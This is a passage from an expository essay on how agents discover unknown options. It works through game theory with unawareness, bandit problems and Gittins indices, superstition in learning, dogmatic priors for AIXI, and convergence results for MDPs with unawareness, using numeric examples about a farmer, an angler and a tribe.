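Schipper assumes that players choose *rationalizable* strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is best under a belief that the other players are as rational as their moves so far allow. He proves that every finite game with unawareness has a discovery process with rationalizable play that leads to a self-confirming game, and that this game has a self-confirming equilibrium in rationalizable strategies.

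Discovery must eventually stop. There are finitely many trees and finitely many ways to place information sets in them, so a process that kept changing forever would have to return to an earlier game. Because players can gain awareness but never lose it, every game between the first visit and the return would have the same level of awareness. This is possible only if they are all the same game, so the process had already stopped.

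Once discovery has stopped, no rationalizable strategy reveals anything new. Schipper then finds a Nash equilibrium among the rationalizable strategies alone. No player can gain by switching to a non-rationalizable strategy, because a best reply to rationalizable play is itself rationalizable. The players' beliefs are correct and their trees stay the same, so the equilibrium is also self-confirming.

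The argument limits the number of discoveries but not the time between them. In the example with the hay, each player is unaware of one move at the start, so there can be at most two discoveries. Only one ever happens, in the first year.

Players at such a resting point may also be wrong about one another's awareness. Schipper gives an example in which neither player's awareness changes, but one believes that the other discovers something during play. Each is unaware of something the other is aware of, so neither has a game tree detailed enough to represent the situation correctly.

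### What the assumptions cost

Schipper's players are impatient, meaning that each cares only about the current round. This keeps the model simple but leaves out exploration. He illustrates the drawback with a game between two partners who always receive the same payoff. The first player can end the game at once, giving each of them 4. If he continues, he has one move that yields 3 for certain, as far as he knows, and others that yield 5 or 0 depending on what his partner does. Only the move that yields 3 lets his partner use an action that the first player is unaware of. A rational but impatient player never chooses that move, because he can get 4 by ending the game. If he were patient and suspected that he was missing something, he might well accept 3 instead of 4 to find out.

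Schipper sketches how to model that suspicion. The player's tree includes a placeholder move that the player thinks of only as "something", with a payoff attached. In the sketch, the player continues and discovers the real action. But the whole decision depends on the placeholder's payoff, which the analyst has to supply, and Schipper offers no theory of what it should be.

The model also leaves out conversation, so the landowner can't tell the contractor about the hay. Telling him would gain her 7 a year, and he would have reason to believe her, because selling the hay would benefit them both. This assumption matters a great deal, since in real life she might solve the problem just by telling him.

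Before the first year, the contractor has the opposite interest. If he told her about the trick with the deposit, she would mow the meadow herself and he would get 0 instead of 10, so he conceals it. But using the trick reveals it, so it works only once. Sometimes nobody has a reason to reveal or hide anything. Schipper mentions an action that is worse for a player than some alternative, whatever the others do. The player would never take that action, so the others can remain unaware of it.

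A player can also inform someone through his actions. In Schipper's example, a version of a standard game, a man and a woman want to spend the evening together, but he prefers boxing and she prefers ballet. He can also stay home for a sure payoff of 2, an option she is unaware of. Boxing together is worth more than 2 to him, and ballet together less.

If she knew he could have stayed at home, she would realize when he comes out that he must be hoping for boxing, and would go there too. Because she doesn't know, she can't infer anything from his coming out. They play on two evenings. He stays at home on the first to make her aware of the option, and comes out on the second, when she can draw the right conclusion. When they next play the two-evening game, she knows about the option from the start, so he can come out on both evenings.

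The restriction to impatient players applies from one game to the next. Here both evenings belong to a single game, so he can plan across them. He has a reason to reveal the option even though he then doesn't use it, because revealing it makes his later behaviour more informative.

In Schipper's main model, players make discoveries only through play, not by inventing moves or hearing about them from strangers. A player who sees a new move also understands at once what it can lead to, and she knows her payoff by the end of the round. Schipper points out that Röntgen discovered X-rays without realizing that they were harmful, but he argues that if players still don't know their payoffs when a round ends, the round doesn't cover the whole relevant situation. That is reasonable, but it means that one harvest cannot count as a round if the pollinators need three years to recover.

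### Whether play settles down as well

Schipper proves that the players' views settle and that an equilibrium then exists. He does not prove that they will play it, and refers to other work on how behaviour converges in games without unawareness. Tada (2022) addresses this gap in two versions of a Chuo University discussion paper, *Unawareness of Actions and Myopic Discovery Process in Simultaneous-Move Games with Unawareness*. In the earlier version, Tada argues that most people are not rational and do not believe that others are, so a model of real behaviour should not depend on rationalizable strategies. Instead, each of his players simply chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round.

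Tada proves that play then ends up within a set of actions that is *closed under rational behaviour*, meaning that if a player believes the others will stay within their part of the set, all his best replies lie within his own part. Players may keep changing their actions within this set. In the heads-or-tails guessing game, for instance, the guesser repeats whatever his opponent last chose, and the opponent chooses the opposite of the last guess. They cycle through all four combinations, so the set they converge to contains every action in the game.

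One of Tada's examples ends differently. Colin and David choose at the same time, and each cell lists Colin's payoff, then David's.

| | David: d1 | David: d2 | David: d3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin: c1 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, −1 |
| Colin: c2 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Colin: c3 | −1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

Colin is unaware of his own action c2 and of David's d1. David is unaware of his own d2 and of Colin's c3. Suppose they begin with c1 and d1. Colin discovers d1, and the best reply he knows is c1. The best reply David knows is d1, so they keep playing these actions and get 3 each. Colin could get 5 by switching to c2, but he never discovers it because players in Tada's model discover only what others do. David is in the same position with d2.

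Colin and David would both be worse off if they were aware of everything. From the same starting point, Colin would switch to c2 and David to d2, and they would stay there with a payoff of 1 each. As things are, each can see that the other is passing up a payoff of 5, and may conclude that the other is irrational. Lasting unawareness therefore benefits Colin and David, although it keeps the landowner and the contractor from a better outcome.

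Tada also doubts that Schipper's existence result holds in his own framework, where players can be wrong about what others are aware of. He offers an example in which the players have stopped making discoveries but one player keeps expecting the wrong move. But in the printed example, a player chooses an action outside the view Tada assigns to her, so the example doesn't settle the question. Tada leaves open the conditions under which the result would hold.

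He also criticizes an assumption his model shares with Schipper's, that players understand whatever they see. A small child, for example, can listen to adults talking without being able to follow them or join in. Neither model explains where players' views in the first round come from.

### Building a view from habit and occasional trials

Kaneko and Kline (2008), in *Inductive game theory*, try to explain where such views come from. Their player starts with almost no beliefs about the game. She follows a habit, which may be a local custom, and occasionally tries something else to see what happens. Experiences that occur often enough enter her long-term memory, and the rest fade. At some point she builds a model of the game from what she remembers and works out the best strategy within that model. That strategy becomes her new habit, and she may then experiment again.

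In one of Kaneko and Kline's examples, a two-player game has seven points that the first player could remember: two where she makes a move and five where the game ends. If both players keep to their habits, she sees only two. If she sometimes tries her other opening move while her opponent keeps to his habit, she sees a third. She can reach the other four, including her own second move, only if he departs from his habit. If she remembers only her own moves, her model may leave him out, and the same action may seem to have different results for no reason.

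Trials have to be rare. A player's trial shows what her move does only if the others are behaving as usual, so if everyone experimented all the time, nobody would learn much. *Inductive Game Theory* (Kaneko and Matsui, 1997) introduced the theory and showed that its stationary states are Nash equilibria. This is fairly intuitive, since a player who occasionally tries other moves against the others' habits is testing whether her strategy is a best reply to theirs. Under this theory, the tenant with the leaking roof would sooner or later ask for a repair and get one.

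A player may know which actions benefit her without understanding the society she lives in. Kaneko and Matsui were mainly interested in the views that people form from such experiences, and applied the theory to discrimination. Kaneko and Kline attribute the prejudices in that work to limited experience and a limited understanding of the game.

Schipper objects that this approach assumes people already behave regularly at the start, whereas in his meadow-like example the first round of rational play changes what a player will do next. He also objects that it postulates trials without giving the players a reason to make them. But his own players have the opposite limitation, since they never try anything that seems like a bad choice given their current beliefs.

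Occasional trials would do little for the contractor once the landowner has gone back to mowing. If only she makes a trial, she hires him and he takes the deposit, while if only he is willing to try careful mowing, she doesn't hire him. Both must depart from their habits in the same year to discover that he could sell the hay. Suppose each makes a trial one year in twenty, independently of the other, and half of his trials would be careful mowing. They would then make the discovery about once in 800 years. In a faster game, 800 rounds might not take long, but Kaneko and Kline's players could still forget such a rare event before it affected their habits.

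## Bayesian theory: why a rational learner may stop exploring

Unlike Kaneko and Kline's players, a patient Bayesian learner has a reason to explore, because what she finds out today can improve her later choices. She weighs that benefit against what she expects to give up by experimenting, and sometimes she rationally stops before she knows the truth.

Economists and statisticians study this choice as a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A learner repeatedly chooses among the same options without knowing how well each one pays, and she sees only the payoff of the one she takes. Bergemann and Välimäki's *Bandit Problems* describes a trade-off between exploration and *exploitation*, which is taking the option she currently believes is best.

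### One empty morning

Suppose an angler goes fishing every morning. She knows from long experience that she catches a fish half the time at her usual spot. At a new spot, the chance of a fish is either 0.8 or 0.3, and she thinks these are equally likely. A fish is worth 1 to her.

If she looks only one morning ahead, she tries the new spot, because she expects 0.55 fish there (the average of 0.8 and 0.3) and 0.5 at her usual spot. Suppose she catches nothing. The probability of this was 0.2 if the new spot is good and 0.7 if it is bad, so by Bayes' rule her probability that it is good falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.35), or 0.22. She now expects 0.41 fish a morning there, so she goes back to her usual spot. She learns nothing about the new spot while fishing at the usual one, so her estimate stays at 0.41 and she never tries the new spot again.

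If the new spot is good, she gives it up in this way one time in five. She may also start well and give up later, for instance after one fish and two empty mornings. In total, she abandons a good spot about 31 per cent of the time. She eventually leaves a bad spot, because the empty mornings accumulate as long as she keeps going there. As with the farmer, only the pessimistic mistake lasts, but the angler's pessimism is a reasonable response to what she saw.

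### How much patience a trial needs

Now suppose that one visit settles the matter, because the water at the new spot is so clear that she can count the fish. Let *q* be her probability that the spot is good, and let *d* be her discount factor, the weight she gives to each morning relative to the one before. A visit is worthwhile if

(1 − *d*)(0.3 + 0.5*q*) + *d*(0.5 + 0.3*q*) > 0.5

The first term is her expected catch today. The second is her expected catch on later mornings, when she will get 0.8 if the spot turned out to be good and go back to 0.5 if it didn't. The weights 1 − *d* and *d* make the sum an average per morning.

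At *q* = 0.1, she gives up 0.15 fish today by making the visit and gains an expected 0.03 fish on each later morning. The visit is worthwhile only if all the later mornings together, after discounting, count more than five times as much as today.

| Probability that the spot is good | Discount factor must exceed | Later mornings needed, after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 65 |
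| 0.001 | 0.9985 | 665 |
| 0 | no value below 1 is enough | no number is enough |

When *q* is small, making it ten times smaller requires about ten times as many later mornings. If *q* is zero, she expects no gain on any of them, so patience makes no difference.

One visit usually doesn't show how good an option is, so the learner has to decide after each visit whether to go again. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, describes two hidden lists of rewards. Each time, the learner uncovers the next number on one list, while the other list stays unchanged. When options don't change while she isn't trying them, and trying one reveals nothing about another, she can score each option separately and choose the one with the highest score. This score is called the *Gittins index*, after the statistician John Gittins. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and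 Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market*, applies the rule to job search and occupational choice.

For any rule about when to stop taking an option, we can divide the expected discounted reward up to the stopping point by the expected discounted number of tries. The option's index is the highest such ratio across all possible rules. It is usually higher than the option's expected payoff, because the learner can keep taking the option if it pays well and stop if it doesn't.

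With a discount factor of 0.9, the new spot has these values:

| Visits so far | Expected catch on the next visit | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| One, empty | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Two, both empty | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The usual spot has an index of 0.5, so the patient angler tries the new spot again after one empty morning, even though she expects to catch less there than at the usual spot. She gives up after two empty mornings. Her chance of abandoning a good spot falls from about 31 per cent to about 8 per cent. More patience would lower it further, but never to zero as long as she discounts the future at all, because a long enough run of empty mornings always brings the new spot's index below 0.5.

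### Learning that stops short of the truth

Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) applied this reasoning to a shop that doesn't know how many of its customers would buy at each of two prices. A shop that follows the best possible plan may still settle on the less profitable price and stay there. Two shops with identical customers can charge different prices in the long run because one of them happened to sell little when it tried the better price.

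In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied a more general problem, in which an agent can give up some expected reward now for information that may raise her rewards later. They found that, under general conditions, her beliefs settle in the long run, but not always on the truth. Whether the best plan leads to complete learning depends on the problem.

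Learning remains incomplete when the learner settles on an option, like the farmer's spraying or the angler's usual spot, whose results can't show which of her remaining hypotheses is true. If the two fishing spots shared a stock of fish, the angler's catches at her usual spot would keep giving her information about the new one, and she might eventually go back to it. Easley and Kiefer include bandits with related options among their special cases. The simple index rule doesn't apply to these bandits because the value of trying one option includes what the learner finds out about the others.

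### Information that could not change the choice

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by making her best choice after an observation rather than without it. If she would make the same choice whatever she observed, the information has no value to her, however much she would learn.

Suppose the farmer isn't certain that an unsprayed field yields 4 tonnes, and thinks it might yield 3, 4 or 5. He could find out by not spraying for a year, but spraying yields 8, so he would go back to it whatever he found. He therefore expects to lose about 4 tonnes on a trial that wouldn't change what he does afterwards. Being less certain about the unsprayed yield gives him no reason to run the trial as long as every yield he considers possible is below 8.

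If he gave the true figure of 10 tonnes a probability of 0.1 and 4 tonnes the rest, he would expect a trial to lose him 3.4 tonnes in the present year and gain him 0.2 tonnes in each later year. He would run it if he gave the later years together more than 17 times the weight of the present one. So a trial can be worthwhile by this calculation only because of a possibility he already takes seriously. A trial he ran for another reason might reveal something he had never imagined, but he can't include that discovery in the benefits beforehand.

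The agent in Halpern and colleagues' basic model also makes no allowance for surprises, even if they have already forced her to abandon her beliefs several times. Halpern and colleagues also sketch an agent who does allow for surprises by assigning a value to the unforeseen, but this requires a different theory of choice.

### Patient players and the judgment of the river

In games, patience can eliminate some of the false beliefs that self-confirming equilibrium allows. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, model large populations in which new players keep replacing old ones and each player learns by Bayes' rule only from their own matches. If players live long and are very patient, the steady states approximate Nash equilibria.

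Ann and Bob were each sure that a complaint would raise their own rent, but this result means that their silence can't last in a population of patient, open-minded tenants. Young tenants would complain a few times to see what happened, and in at least one of the two roles they would find that complaining leaves them better off.

*Superstition and Rational Learning*, a later paper, makes "open-minded" precise by restating the result for *non-doctrinaire* priors, which have a continuous density that is positive everywhere except possibly at the extremes. A player with such a prior may think it very likely that a landlord would raise his rent, but he isn't certain. The result doesn't apply to the tribe that never misses its dawn ritual, however long its members live, because they are certain.

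*Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2003) also asks which false beliefs survive among patient players who do explore. Its example comes from the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. This law seems to depend on a false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the authorities used such an elaborate procedure when they could just tell people that lightning strikes criminals.

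They answer that a patient young person would test the lightning story by committing a few crimes. He would find that lightning is no more likely to strike criminals than anyone else, and he would keep committing crimes.

The story about the river is harder to test. Suppose half of those who leap in drown, guilty or not, a crime or a false accusation brings a gain of 2, and punishment brings a loss of 10.

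| Choice | What the person expects | What he would get on average |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect commits a crime and faces an honest accuser | −3 | −3 |
| Accuser names the guilty man | −5 | −5 |
| Accuser names an innocent man | −8 | −3 |

A suspect who commits no crime gets 0, so young people who try crime learn that it leaves them worse off and stop. An honest accuser gets −5 on average, because a guilty suspect survives half the time. The accuser would do better by lying, but he believes the innocent never drown, so he expects 2 − 10 = −8 from a lie and tells the truth.

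He could discover his mistake by making one false accusation, but he can make one only after a crime, and crimes are rare because most people have learned not to commit them. What he learned would be of little use to him, since he might wait a long time for another chance to apply it. The angler would face the same difficulty if she could go to the new spot only one morning in twenty. With a discount factor of 0.99 per morning, the factor between opportunities would be about 0.82, just below the 0.83 she needs at *q* = 0.1.

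Whether a very patient accuser would still make the experiment depends on the order in which Fudenberg and Levine take their limits. They let lives become very long first, then let patience increase. For any given degree of patience, experiments take up a smaller share of a longer life, so crimes become rarer, and so do the accuser's chances to experiment. They prove that, for some open-minded priors, the honest accusations and the false belief behind them survive. The proof covers only games that meet certain conditions, including that each player moves at most once along any path. They also note that an accuser who is himself the criminal may get to make accusations often, which would weaken the argument.

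*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009), a review of the field, stresses that the 1993 result derives the amount of experimentation from what players expect to gain, instead of assuming a schedule of endless trials. That result shows that patient players experiment enough to rule out outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria, but not that they correct every mistake about situations their own choices seldom bring about.

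### Priors that make every departure look fatal

Even a patient agent that gives the truth some probability may never find it. Suppose the ritual takes effort worth 1 a day, so a day with a sunrise is worth 9 with the ritual and 10 without it. The tribe now gives a probability of 0.01 to the sun rising without the ritual.

If a missed ritual would bring only one day of darkness, skipping it once would lose the tribe an expected 8.9 today and gain them 0.01 on each later day. A tribe that took more than 890 later days into account would try it. But if they believe that a missed ritual would bring darkness forever, skipping is worth 10 a day with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. However patient they were, they would skip it only if they were more than 90 per cent sure that the sun would rise without it.

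Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general result of this kind for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is a Bayesian learner whose prior gives some weight to every environment a computer could simulate, which is about as broad as a prior can be. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and maximizes the discounted total.

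Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* for an arbitrary computable policy (a complete rule for what to do after any history). They start with an ordinary prior of this broad kind and mix in a "hell" environment, which behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives the agent a reward of 0 forever after its first departure. The mixture weights the hell environment and the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number.

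As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.1, the agent keeps assigning the hell environment a probability of about 0.91. Even if, under the ordinary prior, departing led to the maximum reward of 1 forever, the agent would value departing at only about 0.09. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects an average reward of more than 0.1 from doing so. In a bandit problem, it can get stuck on any option that gives a reward above zero.

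The agent's estimate of how well its own policy performs still converges to the truth while it follows that policy, but the agent doesn't learn how much better it could have done.

Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent gets a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a policy that predicts only a third of the digits correctly, which is worse than random guessing. An impatient agent, which cares only about the next reward, succeeds at the same task because it ignores a hell that begins later.

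The problem also goes away in some environments where no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter cite a result for *ergodic* environments, in which the agent can always get from any situation to any other. If a Bayesian agent knows its environment is ergodic and plans further and further ahead as time passes, it eventually does as well as possible.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that dogmatic priors are unnatural, but they point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. A prior with this structure doesn't seem far-fetched to me as a description of some human beliefs, because people do teach one another that leaving a way of life brings irreversible ruin.

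### What it means that stopping is optimal

A defender of Bayesian decision theory might reply that a learner who stops exploring has done nothing wrong. She has followed the plan with the highest expected payoff, and ensuring that she never gives up on a good option would take more exploration than the assurance is worth.

This is true of the angler. Suppose half of all new spots really are good, as she assumes. Then about 7.5 per cent of the spots she abandons after catching nothing on the first two mornings will be good, which is the probability she gives them. She knows she will sometimes abandon a good spot. Over many rivers, she will still do better on average than an angler with the same discount factor who always makes a third visit.

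The farmer's choice is optimal in the same sense, but he is losing 2 tonnes a year and thinks he is losing nothing. His choice is optimal because it fits his beliefs, so its optimality is no evidence that those beliefs are true.

Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, there is a prior under which the policy comes as close as one likes to the best possible score. Anyone who defends a habit as optimal given the agent's prior therefore has to defend the prior as well.

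But anyone who tells the farmer to explore needs a prior too. We recommend an unsprayed year because we know about the pollinators. Without that knowledge, a general policy of trying everything would also lead to trials that do serious harm. Leike and Hutter raise this worry about agents with an added drive to explore, which may have to take actions they expect to be very damaging or dangerous.

The farmer could limit the cost of his experiment by leaving just one strip of his field unsprayed, whereas a tribe that fears permanent darkness can't run its experiment on a small scale. But even a small trial costs the farmer some money, and if he can't think of any result that would change what he does, he will calculate that he should skip it.

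## Convergence theorems: how much exploration reveals a missing option

Suppose the farmer now decides at random whether to spray, skipping the spray in year *t* with probability *e*(*t*), whatever he believes about the yield. He thinks each unsprayed year loses him 4 tonnes, so he wants to make skipping less likely each year. How quickly can he reduce *e*(*t*) and still be sure of learning the truth?

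### Trying a known option often enough

That depends on the sum *e*(1) + *e*(2) + *e*(3) + … If the draws are independent and the sum is infinite, he is certain to keep having unsprayed years forever. If the sum is finite, he is certain to stop having them at some point, and he may never have one at all. (These are the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas of probability theory.)

Say he starts drawing lots in year 2. If *e*(*t*) is 1/*t*, the chance that he has sprayed every year up to year *n* is

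1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*n* − 1)/*n* = 1/*n*

This chance is 1 per cent by year 100 and keeps falling towards zero. If *e*(*t*) is 1/*t*², the chance is (*n* + 1)/(2*n*), which never falls below a half, so about half the farmers who follow this rule never skip the spray.

One unsprayed year is enough for the farmer, because the yields never vary. The angler needs more visits, because a few empty mornings can mislead her about a good spot. If she visits the new spot with probability 1/*t* on morning *t*, she will keep returning indefinitely, and her average catch there will approach the true average. She expects to make only six or seven such visits in the first 1,000 mornings, so she loses very little of her total catch by exploring. Visiting on a fixed 5 per cent of mornings would give her an accurate average sooner, but if the spot is bad, she would keep catching fewer fish on those mornings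 forever.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, call the 1/*t* rule *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration*. Such a rule tries every option infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring, while the probability of taking the option that looks best approaches one. The 1/*t*² rule doesn't qualify because it stops exploring, nor does the 5 per cent rule, which never becomes greedy.

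The guarantee concerns the infinite long run, so it may not help an angler with only one lifetime. Under the 1/*t* rule, the chance that she makes no visit after morning *n* and up to morning *m* is *n*/*m*. After morning 100, her chance of at least one more visit doesn't reach 95 per cent until morning 2,000.

The draws also have to be independent. Suppose the farmer tosses a coin in the first spring and uses the result for every later year. His probability of skipping the spray is one half in each year, so the probabilities sum to infinity, but there is still a one-half chance that he sprays every year.

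Slow effects are harder to discover. If the pollinators need three years to recover, the farmer sees a 10-tonne harvest only in his fourth unsprayed year in a row. Under the 1/*t* rule he has infinitely many unsprayed years, but the chance that a run of four begins in year *t* is less than 1/*t*⁴, and the sum of these chances is finite. The probability that he ever has such a run is under 1.4 per cent.

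He could solve this by keeping a separate count for each situation, such as a field he sprayed last year or a field that has gone one year without spray. He would then reach the fourth year repeatedly. But he would keep separate counts only if he already suspected that a field's history matters.

### Looking for an option one has not thought of

An agent can draw lots only among options it knows about. The farmer knows he could leave his field unsprayed, so he can include that option in the draw, but an angler can't include fishing at dusk if she has never thought of it.

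Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, ask when an agent who is unaware of some of her options can still learn to do well. They start from the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard model of repeated choice in which an agent moves among a finite set of states. Her current state and action determine the probabilities of her next state and her reward, regardless of her earlier states and actions. In an *MDP with unawareness*, she begins with only some of the actions in mind and cannot take the others.

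The agent has one extra action in every state, called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged and may bring a new action to mind. For a chess player, exploring means thinking, which wastes time if it turns up no new move. The agent may also be unaware of some states, but Halpern, Rong and Saxena consider this a smaller problem, because standard methods can handle the case where she reaches an unfamiliar state and knows what she can do there.

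The *discovery probability* *D*(*j*, *t*) is the chance that her *t*-th attempt at exploring a state succeeds, given that *j* actions remain undiscovered there and her previous *t* − 1 attempts failed. Its dependence on *t* varies with the kind of search:

- Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has a better chance with each failure, because less of the surface remains.
- Someone testing possibilities at random has the same chance every time.
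- Someone looking for a proof may have a smaller chance with each failure, because she comes to doubt that a proof exists.

Under the model's assumptions, *D* never falls as *j* rises, so having more missing actions never makes it harder to discover one. The last missing action is therefore the hardest to discover, which is why the main theorem is about *D*(1, *t*).

### When discovery is certain and when it is not

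An agent learns to act *near-optimally* if, for any margin ε and any failure probability δ above zero, her average reward eventually stays within ε of the best achievable average with probability at least 1 − δ. Halpern, Rong and Saxena prove two results:

- If *D*(1, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + … is infinite, she can learn to act near-optimally.
- If the sum is finite and *D*(1, *t*) is below one for every *t*, there is some fixed shortfall that no method can guarantee to avoid.

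The negative result assumes that at least one action is missing, that the highest possible reward exceeds what the agent could earn with the actions she knows, and that she knows of at least two states from the start. If there is only one state, the result instead requires the sum of *D*(*j*, *t*) to be finite, where *j* is the number of missing actions. When there are several states, she can't rule out that the one that matters has only one missing action, but a single state must contain all *j* of them, which may make the first one easier to discover.

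The negative result holds even if the decision maker knows every state, the total number of actions, the effects of the actions she is aware of and the highest possible reward. It is a worst-case result over all the problems that fit what she knows, so she may still succeed by luck on a particular problem.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose the angler catches 0.5 fish a morning, and the only method she hasn't thought of would catch 0.8. She can spend a morning exploring, which here means trying odd things with her tackle and catching nothing. The table compares three kinds of search.

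| Chance that attempt *t* succeeds | Found within 10 attempts | Found within 100 attempts | Attempts for 95% | Attempts for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 45% | 49.5% | never | never |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 91% | 99% | 19 | 99 |
| 0.01 every time | 10% | 63% | 299 | 459 |

The chance of 1/(*t* + 1)² is an example from the paper. After *t* attempts, the probability that she has found nothing is (*t* + 2)/(2*t* + 2), which is always more than a half. Even if she knew that exactly one method was missing and that it brings 0.8 fish, she could not expect more than 0.65 fish a morning in the long run, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8.

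Early results are a poor guide to which search will eventually succeed. The search that can fail forever has a 25 per cent chance of success on the first attempt, while the steady search has a 1 per cent chance. The steady search's cumulative chance of success doesn't overtake the other's until the 68th attempt. Long-run success depends on whether the chance of success on each attempt holds up after many failures.

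The positive result holds whenever the agent can test possibilities at random from a finite set, because the chance of finding a missing option is then the same on every try and the sum of these chances is infinite. Halpern, Rong and Saxena give the example of learning to fly a model helicopter, whose controls can be divided into a finite number of settings. The negative result applies to searches that become less productive as they go on.

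### How many attempts to make before giving up

An agent who has explored a state without success doesn't know whether she has missed something or there was nothing to find. Halpern, Rong and Saxena give her a stopping rule. Let *N* be an upper bound on the number of states. She makes *K*₀ attempts in each state, where *K*₀ is the smallest number *M* such that

*D*(1, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + … + *D*(1, *M*) ≥ ln(4*N*/δ)

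The rule works because 1 − *x* is never more than e⁻ˣ. If there is something to find, the chance that *M* attempts all fail is at most the product of the terms 1 − *D*(1, *t*), which is at most e raised to minus the sum above. After *K*₀ attempts, this chance is no more than δ/4*N*. Across all *N* states, the chance of missing something is therefore at most δ/4, and the rest of δ is available for mistakes about what the known actions do.

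If δ = 0.2, the angler, who has one state, accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing the method. *K*₀ is then 30 if her chance of success is 1/(*t* + 1) and 300 if it is always 0.01. Both values are conservative, since the table gives 19 and 299. If the chance is 1/(*t* + 1)², the sum never exceeds 0.65, so no number of attempts satisfies the rule.

Their algorithm, URMAX, builds this rule into RMAX, an older algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz. RMAX assumes that any action the agent hasn't tried often enough earns the highest possible reward. This optimism keeps her trying unfamiliar actions until she has measured what they do, and protects her from pessimism like the farmer's. URMAX adds the explore action, and after *K*₀ attempts at exploring in a state, it sets the value of exploring there to minus infinity.

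URMAX doesn't require the number of states, the number of actions or the highest reward as inputs. It starts with low guesses for all three, computes a plan, follows the plan for a long time, raises each guess by one and begins again. These long runs keep the average reward high while it tests the new guesses. The algorithm never ends, and the agent eventually acts near-optimally but may never know that she is doing so.

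### Polynomial and exponential time

An infinite sum guarantees discovery but puts no limit on how long it takes. Computer scientists usually call a method feasible if its running time is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities that make the problem hard. One of those quantities here is 1/δ, which measures how certain the agent wants to be. If the running time is *exponential*, each small increase in certainty multiplies it.

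Halpern, Rong and Saxena show that polynomial time is enough if the sum of the first *T* discovery probabilities is at least *m*₁ ln *T* + *m*₂ for some constants *m*₁ > 0 and *m*₂. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, by Rong, Halpern and Saxena, restates this condition as necessary as well as sufficient. A discovery probability of 1/(*t* + 1) on attempt *t* only just meets it. At that rate, cutting the risk of missing the method to a tenth of its current value takes about ten times as many attempts. At a steady 1 per cent, it takes only about 230 more attempts.

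If the sum grows like the logarithm of a logarithm, the time becomes exponential. Suppose the angler's chance of having found nothing after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + ln(*t* + 1)). That chance still falls to zero, so she is certain to find the method eventually. But she needs about 178 million attempts for a 95 per cent chance, and roughly 10⁴³ for 99 per cent.

She can cause this herself by exploring too seldom. Suppose her *t*-th attempt succeeds with probability 1/(*t* + 1), but she makes attempts only according to the 1/*t* rule for her mornings. Either rule alone is harmless, but with both she must wait about 270 million mornings before she can expect to have made the 19 attempts she needs for a 95 per cent chance of success.

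A polynomial-time guarantee may not help her either. If the chance of success is 0.1/(*t* + 1), the sum still grows in proportion to ln *T*, but she needs about 15 trillion attempts to be 95 per cent sure of succeeding. The other part of the bound is also large, because URMAX counts an action as known only after trying it more than (4*NTR*/ε)³ times, where *R* is the highest reward and *T* is now the time a good plan needs to show its value. With *N*, *T* and *R* all equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the angler has to try each method 64,001 times, which takes 175 years per method at one try each morning. Worst-case proofs often have such large constants, and she could certainly learn with fewer tries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

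### What the agent must already know

The theorem is about an agent who suspects that there are actions she hasn't thought of, but can't say what they are. This suspicion is called *awareness of unawareness*. Halpern, Rong and Saxena say that if an agent lacks it, we can ignore the actions she is unaware of, since she will never look for them. That reasonably describes how she will behave, but it leaves out the farmer, who has never suspected that he is missing anything about his spray.

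She must also have some way to explore. The model treats exploring as a single, unspecified action, though the paper suggests there might be several kinds. A video-game player can press buttons at random, but the equivalent is less clear for a farmer who has never thought about pollinators. He could read a farming magazine or walk around the field at noon, and his chance of discovery would depend heavily on which he chose.

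URMAX also needs the values of *D*(1, *t*). I find this the hardest assumption to accept, because the agent must know how difficult it is to find something she can't describe. Suppose the angler believes that her chance of success is 1/(*t* + 1), and stops after 30 failures because a search that long would have found the method 97 times in 100. If the chance is actually 1/(*t* + 1)², the same search would have found it only 48 times in 100.

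She can't detect her mistake from her failures alone. If she initially thought a method was as likely to exist as not, then after 30 failures the probability that she has missed one should be 3 per cent under the first formula and 34 per cent under the second. She needs to know which formula is right to interpret her failures. When she draws at random from a finite set, she can work out the answer from the size of the set and the number of useful items in it, but somebody must already have drawn up the set.

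The assumption that *D* never falls as *j* rises matters too. In another of the paper's examples, *D*(*j*, *t*) is 1/(*t* + *j*), so each attempt is less likely to succeed when more actions are missing. An agent who knows that at most ten actions are missing needs 190 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If she has no upper limit, no number of attempts guarantees her that chance. After *t* failures, there might be 9*t* actions still to find, in which case there was a 90 per cent chance that all *t* attempts would fail. The best of those actions could be worth ten times what she has now.

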